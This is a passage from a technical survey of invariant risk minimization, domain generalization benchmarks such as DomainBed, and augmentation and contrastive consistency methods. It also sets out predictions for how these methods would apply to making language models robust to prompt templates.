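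If the features mix linearly and the predictor is linear, the result has a sharp threshold. When $E > d_e$, every nontrivial solution that satisfies the IRM constraint uses no spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. When $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects the wrong solution, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

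For example, suppose cow photographs tend to have greener ground and cloudier skies than camel photographs, and each of these two spurious features has a noise variance of 1. In the first collection, the ground averages $+3$ for cows and $-3$ for camels, and the sky averages $+1$ and $-1$. In the second collection, these averages are swapped, so the ground averages $\pm1$ and the sky $\pm3$. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages $+4$ for cows and $-4$ for camels in both collections, with a variance of 2. The same rule for predicting the label from the sum is optimal in both collections, and the sum also satisfies the class-wise matching condition of the previous section.

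The sum can also predict the animal better than its shape does. Suppose the shape averages $\pm1$ with a variance of 1, perhaps because many animals are partly hidden. With equal numbers of cows and camels, a predictor that uses only the shape is wrong on about 16% of photographs, while one that uses only the sum is wrong on about 0.2%. But the predictor that uses the sum would be wrong on nearly every photograph in a collection of cows on sunny beaches, where the averages of the summed features have the opposite signs. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with too few environments, there is a predictor that uses only spurious features, satisfies the constraint and beats the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is stronger than the invariant one.

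A third training collection in which both features average $\pm1$ would exclude the sum, because the sum would average $\pm2$ there. Each new environment removes one such combination, so there must be more environments than spurious dimensions. An earlier result of this kind for linear regression, by Arjovsky and colleagues, required about $d - r + d/r$ environments for inputs with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$. They considered it pessimistic, since two environments had often been enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST is consistent with both views, because it has two environments and only one spurious feature.

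In the non-linear case, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that IRM finds the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training environment's average, large enough to hold nearly all of its data. They then construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside the balls and, like ERM, uses all features outside them. The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with $d_e$, as does the IRM penalty, so this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one on the training data. In a new environment far enough from all the balls, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If that environment reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

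The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it, and there is no particular reason to expect a network to learn a rule that switches at the edge of the training data. But the theorem does show that a nearly perfect value of the IRM objective doesn't guarantee good behavior far from the training environments. The same argument applies to several later variants of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in average error between environments. If new environments are close to the training environments, ERM should already do reasonably well.

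### Spurious invariance

The sum of ground and sky is a spurious invariance. Unlike an ordinary spurious feature, it has the same relation to the label in every training environment, so the training data contain no evidence against it. Comparing the two collections shows that the ground alone is spurious, because its relation to the label changes between them. Neither more photographs from the same collections nor a stricter penalty would help rule out the sum, which requires different environments. The two-bit predictor isn't invariant under the full definition and passes only because the practical test is weak, so a better penalty would rule it out.

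A designer who has identified every truly invariant predictor may still have to choose among several. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which has the same relation to the label in all environments, although no invariant predictor can use both. A predictor using the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. A predictor using the second has a loss below 0.47 in all the training environments, but its loss approaches 0.50 elsewhere. IRM selects the second predictor because its training loss is lower.

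Whether an invariance is spurious also depends on where the model will be used. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, discuss a classifier of animal photographs. If every photograph it will receive shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always adds useful information, so the best predictor uses it. If it might receive photographs taken in complete darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer invariant and no sensible solution exists.

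Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error if every possible environment has a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input adds nothing to what the invariant feature reveals about the label. For a dog photographed on grass, the modified version is a studio photograph of the same dog against an empty background. So a designer has to decide which environments count as possible before looking for an invariance, and can't settle that from the training data.

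### When the penalty helps

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, worked out when IRM has an advantage over ERM. They start with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between environments but the probability of each label given the whole input stays the same. If all environments cover the same inputs, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need about the same amount of data to reach it.

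In the other case, a spurious feature is an effect of the label, or a hidden common cause affects both. The probability of the label given the whole input then changes between environments. For linear and polynomial models, ERM stays biased however much data it has. With enough environments, IRM comes within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right solution if the number of examples grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance allowed in the constraint. This again requires more environments, and their number has to grow as $n^p$ for inputs with $n$ dimensions and a polynomial of degree $p$.

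Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. In three of them, the color depended on the noisy label, on the label noise itself, or on a mixture of the two, and IRM had a lower test error than ERM each time. When the color depended on the label noise, however, IRM's error rate was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM. The two methods performed about the same in the fourth version, where the labels had no noise and the link between color and label came from selecting which images to include.

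The difference comes from what the color adds once the shape is known. In the original Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, and the color helps predict which ones. In the version without noise, the shape already determines the label, so color adds nothing for a network that can recognize digits. Arjovsky and colleagues had similarly argued that if people label images consistently by looking at them, the relation between image and label is stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. ERM can still fail with too little data or too small a network, since a network may learn an easy spurious feature before a harder reliable one. The stable relation between images and human labels may partly explain why IRM didn't consistently beat ERM in a comparison on image benchmarks, described in a later section.

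### Environments inferred from the data

Invariant risk minimization assumes that each training example is labeled with its environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) tries to do without these labels. The method first trains an ordinary model, then divides the training examples into two groups so that the model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible. Finally, it trains an invariant learner with the two groups as the environments.

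On Colored MNIST, the ordinary model relies mostly on color, so the most revealing division puts images whose color matches their label in one group and the rest in the other. These groups differ more sharply than the original environments, and Creager and colleagues got better test accuracy by using them. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species' habitat, their method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by 18% relative to ordinary training. It also improved the worst group's results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

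The method depends on the first model relying on spurious features. Creager and colleagues prove that this model violates the invariance condition most strongly when it uses only those features. If it uses the reliable feature instead, the division may lead the second model to discard that feature.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that no method can reliably identify the invariant feature from inputs and labels alone. Suppose that, in pooled data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and color 85%, with independent errors. The data could come from two environments in which shape always agrees 75% of the time while color agrees 80% and 90%. They could also come from two environments in which color always agrees 85% of the time while shape agrees 80% and 70%. The pooled data are identical, but the invariant feature is shape in the first case and color in the second, so whatever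 a method learns from them is wrong in one of the two cases.

Lin and colleagues built both cases from the same digits and measured test accuracy after reversing the unreliable feature.

| Method | Environments given | Shape is reliable | Color is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Creager and colleagues' method | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

With inferred environments, the result was as good as IRM's in the first case but far worse than ERM's in the second. Only IRM with the true environments did well in both. *ZIN* proves that the same ambiguity arises for a broad class of data, and *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports a similar failure for graph data, where two methods that infer environments did worse than ERM.

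Lin and colleagues' remedy is to use additional information about each example, such as its time or place of recording. They search for the division of the data, based on this information, that violates invariance most, and give conditions under which the search finds the right features. For prompts, a training set made from templates already records which template produced each example. Logs of real prompts don't have style labels, so the groups must be inferred, and a model trained on inferred groups might learn to ignore the content of a question.

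### Domains drawn at random

Rosenfeld and colleagues required success in any new environment, however unusual. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set a weaker requirement. They assume that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same collection and that some classifier in the chosen class has an acceptable error, say at most 30%, in every domain, but not that any feature is invariant. The learner picks the classifier whose worst error over the training domains is lowest.

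After $n$ training domains, the share of new domains in which this classifier's error exceeds the chosen threshold is at most of the order

$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the domains. The quantity $d$, the domain shattering dimension, is the largest number of domains on which the available classifiers can produce every possible pattern of success and failure. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the number of domains really does have to grow in proportion to $d$. This number can be small if the domains are alike. In the worst case it grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, and for a large neural network that gives no useful figure.

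Pooled training with ERM can fail in this setting. Suppose one classifier has 30% error in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and 50% error in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%. For prompts, this would mean selecting a model with a better average score but a much lower score on its worst template.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of $A/E + B$ examples per domain, where $E$ is the number of training domains. More domains therefore reduce the requirement, but never below $B$. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error, so it gives the number of examples needed for this particular guarantee, and smaller samples may still work. The bound on the error in new domains also contains a term for their distance from the training domains, which collecting more examples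 of the same kind doesn't reduce. Zheng also cites earlier work in which a few very different domains were enough for good generalization.

### Two predictions for prompts

None of these works tested prompts, so the predictions here are inferences. The first is that training on a handful of templates won't make a model robust to prompts in general. Prompts vary in wording, layout, language, length, spelling, the order of the options and the text around the question, and five or ten templates contain few of the possible combinations. Training on them should help with new templates that resemble the old ones, but much less with kinds of variation missing from the training templates. We can't use the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues to calculate how many templates are needed, because it counts only features that predict the answer, and nobody knows how many of those a set of prompts contains.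 Their non-linear result is more relevant, since a model can look invariant on all its training templates and behave differently on other prompts.

If the prediction is right, ten templates that differ in many ways should improve robustness more than ten rewordings of one sentence. The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues covers new domains only if they come from the same collection as the training domains, which also suggests drawing templates at random from prompts that users write. An experiment could train one model on templates that differ only in wording and another on templates that differ only in layout, then test both on new wordings and new layouts. Each model should improve mainly on the kind of change it was trained on.

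The second prediction is that the IRM penalty will add little to ERM when the template is independent of the answer by design. If every item appears in every template with the same answer, the best prediction from the whole prompt, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, depends only on the item. With the square loss, the gradient inside the penalty for template $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f^*(X) - Y)\,f^*(X)\big] = 0.$$

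Ordinary training already pushes the model toward $f^*$, where the penalty is zero for every template, so adding the penalty doesn't change the solution. This resembles the covariate shift case of Ahuja and colleagues, except that their theorem requires all environments to cover the same inputs, and two templates never produce the same text. This lack of overlap weakens the penalty further. If a representation keeps the identity of the template, it can satisfy even the full IRM constraint, because no vector occurs under two templates and there is nothing to compare.

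With limited data, ERM may not reach $f^*$, and the penalty could then help by reducing differences in confidence between templates. But it wouldn't target changes in individual answers, which make up much of prompt sensitivity. For example, suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and there are two templates. Under the first, the model's output has the correct sign and magnitude 0.6 for half of the items, and the wrong sign and magnitude 0.2 for the rest. Under the second, the two halves are swapped. Every item gets the right answer under one template and the wrong answer under the other, but the penalty is zero for both templates because it depends only on averages within each one. A consistency loss would be large because it compares the model's outputs for the same item under the two templates.

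## A controlled comparison of invariance methods in vision

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on several domains so that it works on a new one. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for it, and reported accuracy had risen quickly. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, the best published result rose from 69% in 2017 to 84% in 2019. But the papers used different networks, data and ways of choosing training settings, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from the methods themselves.

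Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods under the same conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Ordinary training (ERM) reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, higher than any earlier method they found in the literature, and none of the other eight methods clearly beat it overall.

### Nine methods and seven datasets

Their test suite, DomainBed, includes ERM, IRM and four versions of distribution matching. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) and a class-by-class variant (C-DANN) use a domain classifier. CORAL does without one. It compares only the mean $\mu_e$ of the vectors in each domain and their covariance $C_e$, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. For each pair of domains it adds a penalty of the form

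$$\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e - C_{e'}\|^2.$$

CORAL matches only the mean and covariance of the representations, which can be the same even when the full distributions differ. MMD uses a more sensitive measure of the distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy. The remaining three methods don't match representations. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG favors updates from some training domains that also lower the error on others.

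Two of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. The domains in Rotated MNIST are digits turned by six angles. The other five datasets, including PACS, are natural. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Office-Home shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from camera traps at four locations. DomainNet is by far the largest, with 586,575 images in six styles.

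Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that someone has to fix before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. They also repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which brought the total to 45,900 trained networks. The first version of the paper, from July 2020, gives these average accuracies over the seven datasets, for three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations:

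| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |

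No method beats ERM by more than 0.9 points in any column, whereas selecting models with test data raises ERM's score by 1.9 points. Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first column comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against 41.2% for ERM.

### Choosing settings without test data

In most of machine learning, researchers pick the settings that work best on validation data from the same source as the test data. In domain generalization they have no such data, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. To use any substitute, they have to assume something about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

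The simplest substitute for validation data from the new domain is a held-out part of each training domain, which assumes that the new domain will resemble the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, trains a network on the others, scores it on the held-out domain, and averages the scores. This assumes that the training and test domains come from a common pool. Selecting models by their performance on the test domain isn't a valid way to compare methods, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it only to see what better selection might achieve. They allowed one test-domain evaluation per combination of settings, after training had finished.

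Results on Colored MNIST depend heavily on this choice. DomainBed tests on each of the dataset's three environments in turn, including the one where the correlation between color and label is reversed.

| Settings chosen | ERM, all three | IRM, all three | ERM, reversed colors | IRM, reversed colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| By leaving out one training domain | 34.2 | 36.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
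| On the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

IRM's large advantage appears only in the last row, and all of it comes from the reversed environment. The 65.2% there is close to the original result of Arjovsky and colleagues, who also used test results to choose settings. So some of the 20 combinations produced a network that mostly ignored color, but the training data gave no way to tell which ones.

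This happens because color predicts the label better than shape does in the two ordinary environments, so a network that relies on color does better on validation images from them. The search therefore favors settings under which the IRM penalty has little effect. Holding out one environment for validation doesn't help, because color is reliable in both. It also leaves only one environment for training, so IRM has nothing to compare.

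Leave-one-domain-out validation even hurt performance when the reversed environment was one of the two used for training. A network that learned the color rule of one environment then failed on the other, so the procedure probably selected networks that had learned very little. Both ERM and IRM scored 46 to 50% on the ordinary test environments, about chance.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Even with a strict rule, test data can still have some influence on the outcome. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers can use what worked on the test domain to narrow the range of settings before running DomainBed's procedure. They propose using one set of settings for several test domains. On three domains of NICO++, a collection of photographs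 grouped by background and conditions, choosing settings with test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own settings and by 0.72 points when all three shared them.

### Why ordinary training did so well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did well because they used a larger network than most earlier papers, augmented the data (with random crops, flips and color changes), and tuned carefully. On Rotated MNIST, they also used the full set of digit images instead of the usual 1,000. They cautioned that their result does not refute the earlier work, since the same techniques might improve other methods.

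The ICLR 2021 version measures two of these factors separately. Replacing ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, while augmentation raised it by 0.5. The larger network therefore mattered more than any of the invariance methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the 0.5 points may understate the effect of augmentation, because both networks had already trained with augmentation on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

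The published version covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks, and its numbers differ slightly. With settings chosen on the training domains, average accuracy is 66.6% for ERM, 65.4% for IRM, 66.1% for DANN and 67.5% for CORAL. On Colored MNIST, IRM reaches 67.7% and ERM 57.8% when settings are chosen on the test domain, but 52.0% and 51.5% when they are chosen on the training domains. ERM's 85.5% on PACS is also no longer the best result, since a newer method had reported 87.8%.

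Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state in both versions that no competitor beats ERM's average by more than one point, but in the published table, CORAL averages 65.0 and ERM 63.2 with leave-one-domain-out validation. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but with three repetitions a test can easily miss a gain of a point or two. They advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

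Tuning also produces part of the tie. Most of the methods behave like ERM when the weight of their penalty is close to zero, so a search over weights can choose a small weight and get something like ERM whenever the penalty hurts. The comparison therefore measures how much a practitioner gains by having the penalty available, not how a network with a strongly invariant representation would perform.

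### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

In six of the seven datasets, moving to a new domain changes the images but probably not their correct labels. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labeled as a dog. This resembles the covariate shift case in which Ahuja and colleagues found no advantage for IRM. Colored MNIST is the only dataset in which the link between a feature and the label changes between domains. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scores 11.7 points above ERM on Colored MNIST but averages 1.8 points below it on the other six datasets, so the differences nearly cancel in the overall average.

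Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned how realistic the datasets were. They observed that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task. WILDS, a benchmark from Stanford, includes the hospital images of Camelyon17. It also supplies a standard data split and evaluation for each dataset, according to its *Get started* page, so researchers can test new methods under common conditions.

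Realistic data may still lack the kind of shift that invariance methods address. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern is a warning sign that a benchmark lacks such a shift. If a test set contained shifts that make a shortcut harmful, models that use the shortcut should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data. Where the two accuracies rise together, the shortcuts do no visible harm, so removing them brings no benefit. On this view, ERM's success results from the choice of test sets.

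Averaging may also hide the harm. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this by searching existing test sets for subsets in which the pattern does not hold. Suppose one in ten test photographs shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. A model that uses only the animal's shape gets 80% right on both the usual and the unusual photographs. A model that also uses the ground gets 90% right on the usual photographs and 40% on the unusual ones. The second model scores 85% overall, so it looks better than the first, although it is only half as accurate on the unusual photographs.

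The training domains matter as well as the test domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When color in the new environment had the usual link to the label, accuracy on the reversed environment stayed far below accuracy on the others. When that link was mostly reversed, accuracy on the worst environment came much closer to the median for the methods it compared. A single training environment that contradicts the shortcut can help a great deal, whichever method is used.

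Recent results on text support the criticism of the benchmarks. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) planted shortcuts in three text classification datasets in three ways, then reversed them at test time. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. Like Colored MNIST, these are constructed cases with environments that expose the shortcut. The results show that IRM can help when a harmful shortcut exists, but not how often ordinary tasks contain one.

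### Pretraining on the test domain

DomainBed's networks for natural images were all pretrained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues examined how much of the test accuracy came from this pretraining. They compared fine-tuning an entire pretrained ResNet-50 with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained representation unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, while fine-tuning the entire network gave 65.5%, so the additional learning from the training domains reduced accuracy.

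On PACS, the outcome depended on how closely the test images resembled ImageNet. Training only the last layer reached 97.7% when the test domain was photographs, against 97.4% for full fine-tuning, but only 45.9% when it was sketches, against 77.1%. Yu and colleagues infer that pretraining on labeled ImageNet photographs leaks information about some of the supposedly unseen domains. Fine-tuning may also damage generally useful features, which could explain part of the Office-Home result, but the difference between photographs and sketches fits their explanation better. When they pretrained on unlabeled images instead, full fine-tuning did better on Office-Home too. They recommend this kind of pretraining for comparing methods.

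CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, recognizes objects in paintings and sketches far better than networks trained on ImageNet. Several researchers took this as a sign that it generalizes to new domains. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested whether CLIP had simply seen many paintings and sketches during training. They labeled 19,000 random images from a large web collection by hand and used most of these labels to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures. At least 7.9% of the web collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

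They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

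Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding natural photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets, though they could not test this because their classifiers found only 16 million renditions.

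Earlier work from the same group removed close copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well, so it isn't merely recalling test pictures. But the reduced training set still contained about 11 million renditions, enough to teach the style. Some learning also transferred between the two kinds of image, since networks trained on a larger number of natural photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Broad training data can thus make a model robust to the kinds of variation in that data without making it robust to variation in general.

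### Weight averaging and an explanation for the ties

Some later methods do beat ERM. One is SWAD, which averages a network's weights from many points during training and predicts with the averaged network. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes its advantage over both ERM and the conventional invariance methods as large. Weight averaging doesn't require a penalty for differences between domains, so SWAD's success isn't evidence for invariance losses.

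Vuong and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing conditions that generalization requires from conditions that guarantee it. A predictor has to be optimal in every training domain, and its representation has to keep all the information about the features that determine the label. Neither requirement is enough to ensure success on a new domain. Under their assumptions, a predictor that is optimal in the training domains will succeed everywhere if one of the following also holds:

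- the representation depends only on the features that determine the label;
- the training domains contain every combination of those features with the irrelevant ones;
- the predictor stays optimal under every transformation that leaves those features alone.

Distribution matching aims to meet the first of these conditions, theories of invariant prediction rely on the second, and augmentation aims to meet the third. With only a few training domains, nobody can check whether any of them holds. A matching penalty may also cause the representation to lose information that the predictor needs, a problem that Johansson and colleagues identified in 2019. According to Vuong and colleagues, combining several networks or averaging their weights makes this loss less likely. They also designed a matching method that tries to preserve the needed information, and report that it outperformed the alternatives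 on standard benchmarks.

Their theory assumes that each training domain has unlimited data and that the domains together cover every value of the relevant features. It therefore explains how a penalty can fail even with ample data, but it doesn't address whether a penalty could help by making better use of a small dataset.

### What to expect for prompts

Multi-template training is fine-tuning on the same tasks written in several templates, without an added invariance loss. The vision results suggest that, with equal tuning, adding such a loss will change average accuracy on new templates by about a percentage point or less.

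A template normally changes the prompt but not the correct answer, much as DomainBed's natural domains change the image but not its label. If every item appears in every template, the training data meet the coverage condition of Vuong and colleagues for the training templates, though not for templates that users invent later. Language models have probably also seen many ways of asking a question during pretraining, as CLIP had seen many drawings. A search over the weight of the new loss can always select a value near zero.

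The analogy is weakest for consistency losses, which compare two versions of the same item. None of DomainBed's original nine methods does this, so a tie among them is only indirect evidence about consistency losses. DomainBed also reports average accuracy, and a consistency loss might leave the average unchanged while raising the worst-template score or reducing the number of answers that flip. The prediction also doesn't cover training data in which the template reveals the answer, because IRM did help with that kind of shortcut.

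A fair test would use the same templates and the same number of hyperparameter combinations for every method. It would choose each method's hyperparameters using templates that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, and repeat the procedure several times. If an invariance loss still improved average accuracy on the test templates by several points, the prediction would be wrong. A gain that appeared only when the test templates were used to choose hyperparameters would repeat what happened with IRM on Colored MNIST.

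## Augmentation invariance in vision and what it erases

Augmentation works on single images, while most of the methods described so far compare whole collections of them. A designer picks a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as mirroring a photograph or shifting its colors, and trains the network to give the same result before and after the change. If training succeeds, the network has pairwise invariance to that change.

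Training an image model to ignore augmentations is the closest that vision research comes to training a language model on paraphrases, because the designer decides what to vary and has the original and altered versions of every item. But the designer can leave out a kind of change that occurs in use, or include one that alters the correct answer. Vision researchers have measured the damage from both mistakes.

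### From extra copies to consistency losses

Plain data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training images and keeps their labels. If $q(\hat x \mid x)$ is the distribution of transformed versions $\hat x$ of an image $x$, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p(y \mid \hat x)\big].$$

This objective doesn't compare the two versions directly, so the network becomes invariant only to the extent that it learns the right label for both. Multi-template training works the same way with prompts.

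Plain augmentation needs labels. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, extended the idea to unlabeled data with a method called UDA. The network predicts class probabilities for an unlabeled image, and training pushes its prediction for a distorted copy toward them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabeled}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[H\big(\tilde p(\cdot\mid x),\, p(\cdot\mid \hat x)\big)\big].$$

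$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the second prediction equals the first. The tilde marks a frozen copy of the current network, so training adjusts only the prediction for the distorted image. With 250 labels, UDA reached an error of 5.43% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8% when 10% of the labels were available, but only from 78.4% to 79.1% with all the labels and 1.3 million extra unlabeled images. The smaller gain with all the labels is a reason to expect only modest gains for prompts, where labels are rarely scarce.

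UDA also worked on text. Xie and colleagues made paraphrases by translating sentences into French and back. With 20 labeled film reviews, their classifier had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000. Back-translation gives little control over which keywords survive, so for topic classification they replaced only uninformative words instead.

Their theory pictures the data as a network of points with a link wherever augmentation can turn one example into another. A label then spreads to every example in the same connected group. If there are $k$ equally likely groups and $m$ random labels, the chance that a new example falls in a group without a label is

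$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^m.$$

Suppose augmentation links images into equally sized groups, and a label on one image spreads to the rest of its group. If 40 labels are assigned at random, the chance that a given group gets none is about 1.5% with 10 groups and 67% with 100. Wider augmentation merges groups, so fewer labels are needed. This argument assumes that augmentation never changes the correct label. A single link between a cow image and a camel image would merge their groups and let the wrong label spread.

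FixMatch, by Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), is a simpler relative of UDA. It makes a mildly altered copy, $\alpha(u)$, and a heavily distorted copy, $A(u)$, of each unlabeled image $u$. If the network gives a class $\hat y$ a probability of at least 0.95 on the mild copy, FixMatch uses $\hat y$ as the training label for the distorted copy, with the loss $-\log p(\hat y \mid A(u))$. Otherwise it skips the image.

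With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07%, compared with 54% for the older Π-Model in the same codebase. The Π-Model penalizes differences between its predictions for two mildly altered copies of an image. The methods differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a consistency loss needs strong transformations. Sohn and colleagues also mirrored images at random in every dataset except the one of photographed house numbers, presumably because mirroring can make a digit invalid.

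### Contrastive learning

UDA and FixMatch need some labels to keep the network from giving every image the same output. Contrastive learning prevents this by also pushing different images apart, so it can train a representation without any labels.

In SimCLR, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) take a batch of $N$ images and make two random versions of each, by cropping, distorting the colors and blurring. An encoder turns each version into a representation $h$, and a small additional network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a vector $z$. For two versions $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the contrastive loss is

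$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ versions in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones.

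Take a batch with one cow and one camel, and let $\tau = 0.5$. Suppose the first cow vector has similarity 0.8 to the second cow vector, and 0.2 and 0 to the two camel vectors. Its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6}+e^{0.4}+e^{0}} = -\log\frac{4.95}{7.44} \approx 0.41.$$

If the two cow vectors pointed the same way and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to 0.29. If all four vectors pointed the same way, it would rise to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so the network can't reduce the loss by giving every image the same vector.

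After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head, froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on $h$ with ImageNet labels. Their largest network reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a smaller standard network trained with labels throughout.

If cropping is the only transformation, two versions of a photograph usually share the same colors, so a network can match them by color without recognizing the object. Adding color distortion removes this shortcut. Stronger color distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. A contrastive loss on prompts could have a similar weakness, since two paraphrases of the parking-ticket question both contain the word "parking" and a model could match them by that word alone.

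Several versions of one image are not independent examples, which complicates the theory. *An Analysis of Self-supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples* (Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe, 2026) shows that pooling them is still better than splitting the data into subsets of independent examples. This supports the common practice of using many augmentations per item.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

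Augmentation can make a network very robust to one distortion but leave it near chance on another that looks similar to people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of network from scratch on images of 16 everyday categories, using a different distortion each time. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa.

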